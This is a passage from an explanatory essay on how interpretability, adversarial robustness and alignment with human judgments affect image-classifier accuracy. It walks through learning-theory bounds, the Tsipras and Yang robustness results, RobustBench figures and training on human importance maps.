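The approximation error is the error rate of the best permitted classifier. The estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse one because the training images are a limited sample. Restricting the choice to interpretable classifiers adds no new classifiers, so it can raise the approximation error but not lower it. But it can lower the estimation error, because it leaves fewer classifiers that might fit the training images by chance.

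A standard bound shows how this depends on the amount of data. With probability 1 − δ, the estimation error is at most a constant times

√((V + log(1/δ))/m)

where m is the number of training images. V, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of images that the permitted classifiers can label in every possible way. Four times as many images halve the bound, so a restriction helps most when images are scarce. In this invented example, the first number in each sum is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error:

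| | 1,000 images | 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 3% + 9% = 12% | 3% + 0.3% = 3.3% |
| Restricted | 5% + 3% = 8% | 5% + 0.1% = 5.1% |

A smaller set of classifiers doesn't always need less data, though. When some unrestricted classifier is almost perfect, the bound can shrink in proportion to V/m instead of √(V/m). With 100,000 images, and ignoring constants, an unrestricted set with a V of 1,000 would have a bound of 0.01, while a restricted set with a V of 100 but no near-perfect member would have a bound of about 0.03.

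The analysis also assumes that new images come from the same source as the training images. Preventing the hypothetical skin-cancer classifier from using rulers might lower its accuracy at the first clinic but raise it at the second. A restriction that removes a shortcut can therefore be worth having even if it lowers accuracy on an ordinary test set.

Dziugaite and colleagues add that a readable model may exist but be too hard to find. One example is a rule with three groups of yes-or-no properties, such as "(floppy ears and fur) or (collar and tail) or (snout and no whiskers)". No efficient method can learn such rules in this form from examples, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong. The same rule can also be written as a long list of conditions that must all hold, such as "floppy ears or collar or snout", and a computer can learn this version efficiently. With 20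 properties and their opposites, it has 40³ = 64,000 possible conditions to consider. The two versions make identical predictions, but the readable one takes more computing time to learn.

### Many models with the same accuracy

Rudin expects little or no loss in accuracy because she thinks most problems have a large Rashomon set, which is the set of all classifiers whose error is within a small margin θ of the best. She argues that a large set probably contains at least one interpretable classifier, in which case requiring interpretability raises the approximation error by at most θ. Dziugaite and colleagues credit Lesia Semenova and Rudin with a theoretical tool for identifying problems that have simple and accurate models.

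The chance that a Rashomon set contains a readable model depends on more than the set's size, and even a set of billions of networks might not contain one. Suppose there are 1,000 readable models, each with an independent 1% chance of being in the set. The chance that at least one is in the set is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. If each model's chance is only one in 100,000, that falls to about 1%.

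A short rule about individual pixels has almost no chance of recognising a dog, because moving the dog slightly to the left changes the pixel values. Engineers can get many equally accurate networks by training from different random starting points, but this doesn't show that any of them are interpretable. Rudin's prototype networks avoid pixel rules, but only their last layer is meant to be interpretable. Concept models match the accuracy of ordinary networks on birds but are often less accurate on other image tasks, which suggests that the effect of human-aligned constraints on accuracy depends on the task.

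### A task where robustness must cost accuracy

Requiring a classifier to be robust can reduce its accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a constructed task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of n weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

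With p = 0.95, n = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 for the positive class and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An adversary who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 moves that mean to −0.03, and the sign matches the label only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

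The theorem covers every possible classifier, including ones that combine both kinds of feature. Its proof uses the fact that attacked weak features look exactly like unattacked ones from the opposite class. Let A be how often the classifier goes against both kinds of feature when they agree, and B how often it sides with the strong feature when they disagree. Without an attack, the weak features as a group point to the true class, and the strong feature agrees with probability p. The classifier's standard error rate is therefore

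e = pA + (1 − p)B

Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong class. The strong feature is still right with probability p, so the two kinds now disagree that often, and the classifier is right only if it sides with the strong one. In the remaining cases both are wrong, and it is right only if it goes against both. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most

(1 − p)A + pB ≤ (p/(1 − p)) × (pA + (1 − p)B) = (p/(1 − p)) × e

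The inequality holds whenever p is at least one half. With p = 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

For example, a classifier with 99% accuracy on unattacked inputs can be wrong on at most 1% of them. The two kinds of feature disagree on 5% of unattacked inputs, and the strong feature is wrong on all of these, so the classifier can side with it in at most a fifth of the disagreements. Under attack, the two disagree on 95% of inputs, so siding with the strong feature in a fifth of those cases limits accuracy to 19%.

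Tsipras and colleagues also measured the loss in accuracy on photographs. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against adversaries of different strengths and tested each against an attack of the same strength.

| Largest change to any colour value | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.2% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

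Mixing unmodified images into the training at 8/255 raised standard accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. Srinivas and colleagues found that moderate robust training gave more image-like gradients than very strong training, so engineers who want robustness only to make a network easier to explain may not have to accept the full loss of accuracy.

Adversarial training also improved standard accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, but began to reduce it as the number of images grew. In the invented table of errors above, a restriction likewise helps a learner with 1,000 images and hurts one with a million.

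### A case where one classifier can do both

The proof depends on the classes overlapping, meaning that any combination of feature values in the task could come from either class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, consider separated classes, where every possible image of one class is at least 2r away from every possible image of another. Assigning each image to the nearest class is then perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. For example, an unmodified dog photograph is at distance 0 from the dogs and at least 2r from the cats. If an adversary moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from the dogs and more than r from the cats, so the classifier still labels it "dog".

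To test whether real images are separated, they measured the distance between each image and its closest neighbour in another class. Distance is the largest difference between the two images in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual size of attack | Smallest distance between classes in training images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
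| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The distances are all more than twice the size of the attack, except for a few duplicated or very noisy images in the last two datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

The measurement cannot establish that much, because samples from the task Tsipras and colleagues constructed would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 samples, even the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, and the test requires a difference of only 0.12. The samples would look well separated even though the classes overlap and the trade-off is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers all possible images, while they measured only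 particular ones.

Restricted ImageNet is also an easy case, because it groups the dog breeds into one class. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers on the full ImageNet and found that smaller perturbations were enough to fool the more accurate ones. According to a formula fitted to one set of its results, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts the perturbation needed to fool a classifier by about two-thirds. The paper suggests that a network becomes more accurate partly by becoming more sensitive to small differences, such as those between breeds, and that this sensitivity makes it easier to attack.

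Yang and colleagues have stronger evidence about how training fails. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.8% of its training images, and about 93% after an attack. On new images, it managed only 83.5% and 43.5%. The network had enough capacity to be accurate and robust on the images it had seen, but it generalised badly. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, recovered some of the lost accuracy. On images of house numbers, it raised one robust method's standard accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% and its robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% standard accuracy.

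A flexible network could also memorise the samples in the constructed task, so good results on training images don't show which case applies to photographs. A better test would be to train on more data and see whether the drop in accuracy from human-aligned constraints shrinks. It should shrink if it comes mostly from estimation error, but more data cannot remove the drop when classes overlap.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

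The cost on CIFAR-10 has shrunk. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks from many research groups against strong attacks that may change each colour value by up to 8/255. These are some of its entries as of April 2026:

| Network | Extra synthetic training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, WideResNet-28-10 | None | 94.8% | 0% |
| Robust, WideResNet-34-10 (2018) | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
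| Robust, WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 10 million | 93.7% | 63.9% |
| Robust, WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| Robust, WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Among the three of these networks that share a design, robustness lowers standard accuracy by between one and two and a half points. The robust ones had millions of extra images to learn from, so the comparison probably understates the loss at equal data. The gap also depends on the choice of ordinary network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the top entry, put the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Measured against that figure, the gap is about six points. Even so, the improvement supports the view that much of the original loss came from limited data and imperfect training.

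Two entries are more accurate than the leaderboard's ordinary network. Both reach 95.2% standard accuracy, with robust accuracies of 69.7% and 68.1%, by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. This helps defend against attacks, but it probably doesn't help with explanation, because the ordinary network can bring back the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues wanted training to remove.

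Robust accuracy remains far from perfect, and some of the shortfall may be impossible to remove. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount and quality of data, and predicted that it will level off near 90%. From a small test on attacked images that had fooled their best network, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer matched their original labels. Attacks within the 8/255 limit can therefore sometimes change how people classify an image, and a network trained to ignore all of them would be less like people in those cases.

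Tasks with more classes are harder. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the best robust accuracy as of April 2026 was 42.7%, from a network with 75.2% standard accuracy. RobustBench uses the same kind of attack for this dataset. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported a record robust accuracy of 71.0%, from a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

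### Training on the regions people use

Besides robustness to small changes, human alignment can mean relying on the same parts of an image as people do. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks do this in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. They used maps from two online games in which one player reveals the parts of a photograph that seem most important and a partner tries to recognise the object from those parts alone. ClickMe covered 196,499 ImageNet photographs, and Clicktionary covered 200.

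The researchers computed gradient maps for 84 networks and correlated them with the human maps. They divided each correlation by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the human players, so a score of 100% would mean that a network matches people as well as people match each other. The highest score was 38%, from an older network, DenseNet121. Scores fell among more accurate networks. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet, scored 22%, about the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than a single average of all the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the photograph regardless of what is in it.

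The ClickMe maps may not be purely human, because the partner in that game was a neural network and players may have learned what it could recognise. But the same trend appeared with Clicktionary, where both players were people. The use of gradients is a more serious concern, because in ordinary networks they can highlight changes that never occur in photographs. Newer networks may have noisier gradients without relying on regions that differ more from the ones people use.

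Fel and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that needs no map of the network. They showed 199 people photographs with between 1% and 100% of the important regions visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. The networks did the same task. The researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose for people and for each network as more of the photograph became visible. Again, the more accurate networks resembled people less.

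They then tried to remove the conflict by training networks on the human maps, with the loss

classification loss + λ × (difference between the network's map and the human map)

plus an ordinary penalty on large weights. Before comparing the maps, they put them on a common scale and kept only the regions of above-average importance. They also compared them at several levels of blur, so that the network had to match the general location as well as the details. Photographs without a human map contributed only to the classification loss.

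This training raised a vision transformer's match with the ClickMe maps from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. The three other networks also became more accurate, though one gained only slightly. These gains are consistent with the rule that a restriction cannot improve the best possible classifier, because ordinary training on ImageNet doesn't find that classifier. The human maps may have steered the networks away from features that fit the training images by chance. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, which may be why the transformer benefited most.

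The size of the gain is less certain. Fel and colleagues checked that their training settings reproduced the published accuracy of two of the networks without the human maps. They do not report this check for the transformer, so some of its improvement could come from better settings.

The transformer also became more like people in the animal experiment, a task it wasn't trained on. Training on the maps therefore appears to have changed how the network makes decisions as well as how its maps look. This is reassuring because Geirhos and colleagues warned that engineers can change a network's explanations without changing what it does.

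Fel later tried a stricter approach, limiting networks to functions whose output cannot change more than their input. Yang and colleagues recommend this kind of smoothness for robustness, and Fel linked it to explanations that agree better with human reasoning.

### Whether newer networks continue the trend

Later work mostly measures other kinds of alignment, and the results depend on the kind measured. Colin, Oliver and Serre compared six networks, including DINOv3, from 2025. In their published scores, ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.91 with agreement with fine-grained similarity judgments and −0.71 with agreement with coarse ones. Six networks are too few to make either figure precise, but the figures do not support a general rule that more accurate networks are less human. *More Accurate, Less Human* found that accuracy and agreement with people diverge on silhouettes, which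 is closer to the trend from 2022.

By contrast, Shen and colleagues found that more accurate networks lose less accuracy when limited to a few concepts. This trend was clearest between smaller and larger versions of the same design, and it held whether the concepts were text phrases or groups of image patches. It is compatible with the decline in agreement about image regions, because the concepts need not cover the regions that people use. A network that relies on the background of a photograph can still be easy to describe in concepts if they include "grass" and "sky". However, Shen and colleagues tested only designs from 2022 or earlier, and the decline in agreement has yet to be confirmed or refuted for the newest networks.

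### Training on similarity judgments

Aligning models with human similarity judgments seems to help with some tasks and hurt with others. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lukas Muttenthaler and others in which closer alignment with people improved performance on tasks such as learning from a few examples, detecting anomalies and categorising objects. But DINOv2 lost seven points of ImageNet accuracy after it was tuned on fine-grained judgments.

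The framework of Dziugaite and colleagues offers one explanation. A restriction should help most when a classifier learns a category from a few examples, because those are too few to show which differences matter. ImageNet has more than a million labelled photographs, so a classifier trained on it gains little from human guidance and may lose accuracy when tuning removes useful distinctions. But the studies also used different judgments and methods, so the amount of data may not be the only reason.

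The cost may also depend on how far tuning moves a representation. Born and colleagues, adapting one of Muttenthaler's methods, transform each image's activations x into Wx + b and add a penalty

λ‖W − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves the activations unchanged. A large λ keeps the new representation close to the old one and so protects information that other tasks need. A small λ lets it move further towards the human judgments.

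Human judgments also change with context, and a fixed representation cannot match them all. In one example, people choose the odd one out among pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With a picture of a deer as context, they pick the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals. A model that ignores the context picks the dog and groups the two vehicles. Training a network to always group the pictures one way could weaken a distinction it needs for another task.

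Born and colleagues instead use the context picture to decide which features should count in each comparison. This improved predictions of people's odd-one-out choices by up to 15% compared with a model that ignores context, both for ordinary networks and for ones already tuned on human judgments. If context-dependent comparison also let a network keep its original features for classification, it could avoid some of the accuracy lost through tuning. Researchers could test this by measuring ImageNet accuracy before and after.

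### The costs side by side

The figures below come from different networks and baselines, so each row is a separate comparison. In the restricted ImageNet row, robust self-training means training on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images.

| Restriction | Dataset | Standard accuracy | What was gained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.2% to 89.6% | Robust accuracy, 1.0% to 69.9% | Tsipras and colleagues |
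| Adversarial training, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.2% to 79.6% | Robust accuracy, 0% to 41.9% | Tsipras and colleagues |
| Robust training with 10 million synthetic images, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% to 93.7% | Robust accuracy, 0% to 63.9% | RobustBench |
| Robust self-training, 0.005 | Restricted ImageNet | 93.5% to 92.1% | Robust accuracy, 7.9% to 79.7% | Yang and colleagues |
| Human importance maps, vision transformer | ImageNet | 4% better | Match with human regions, 28.7% to 72.6% | Fel and colleagues |
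| Similarity judgments, DINOv2 | ImageNet | 84% to 77% | Click score, 71.2 to 86.8 | Colin, Oliver and Serre |
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | CUB birds | 82.5% to 80.1% | Concepts that people can correct | Koh and colleagues |
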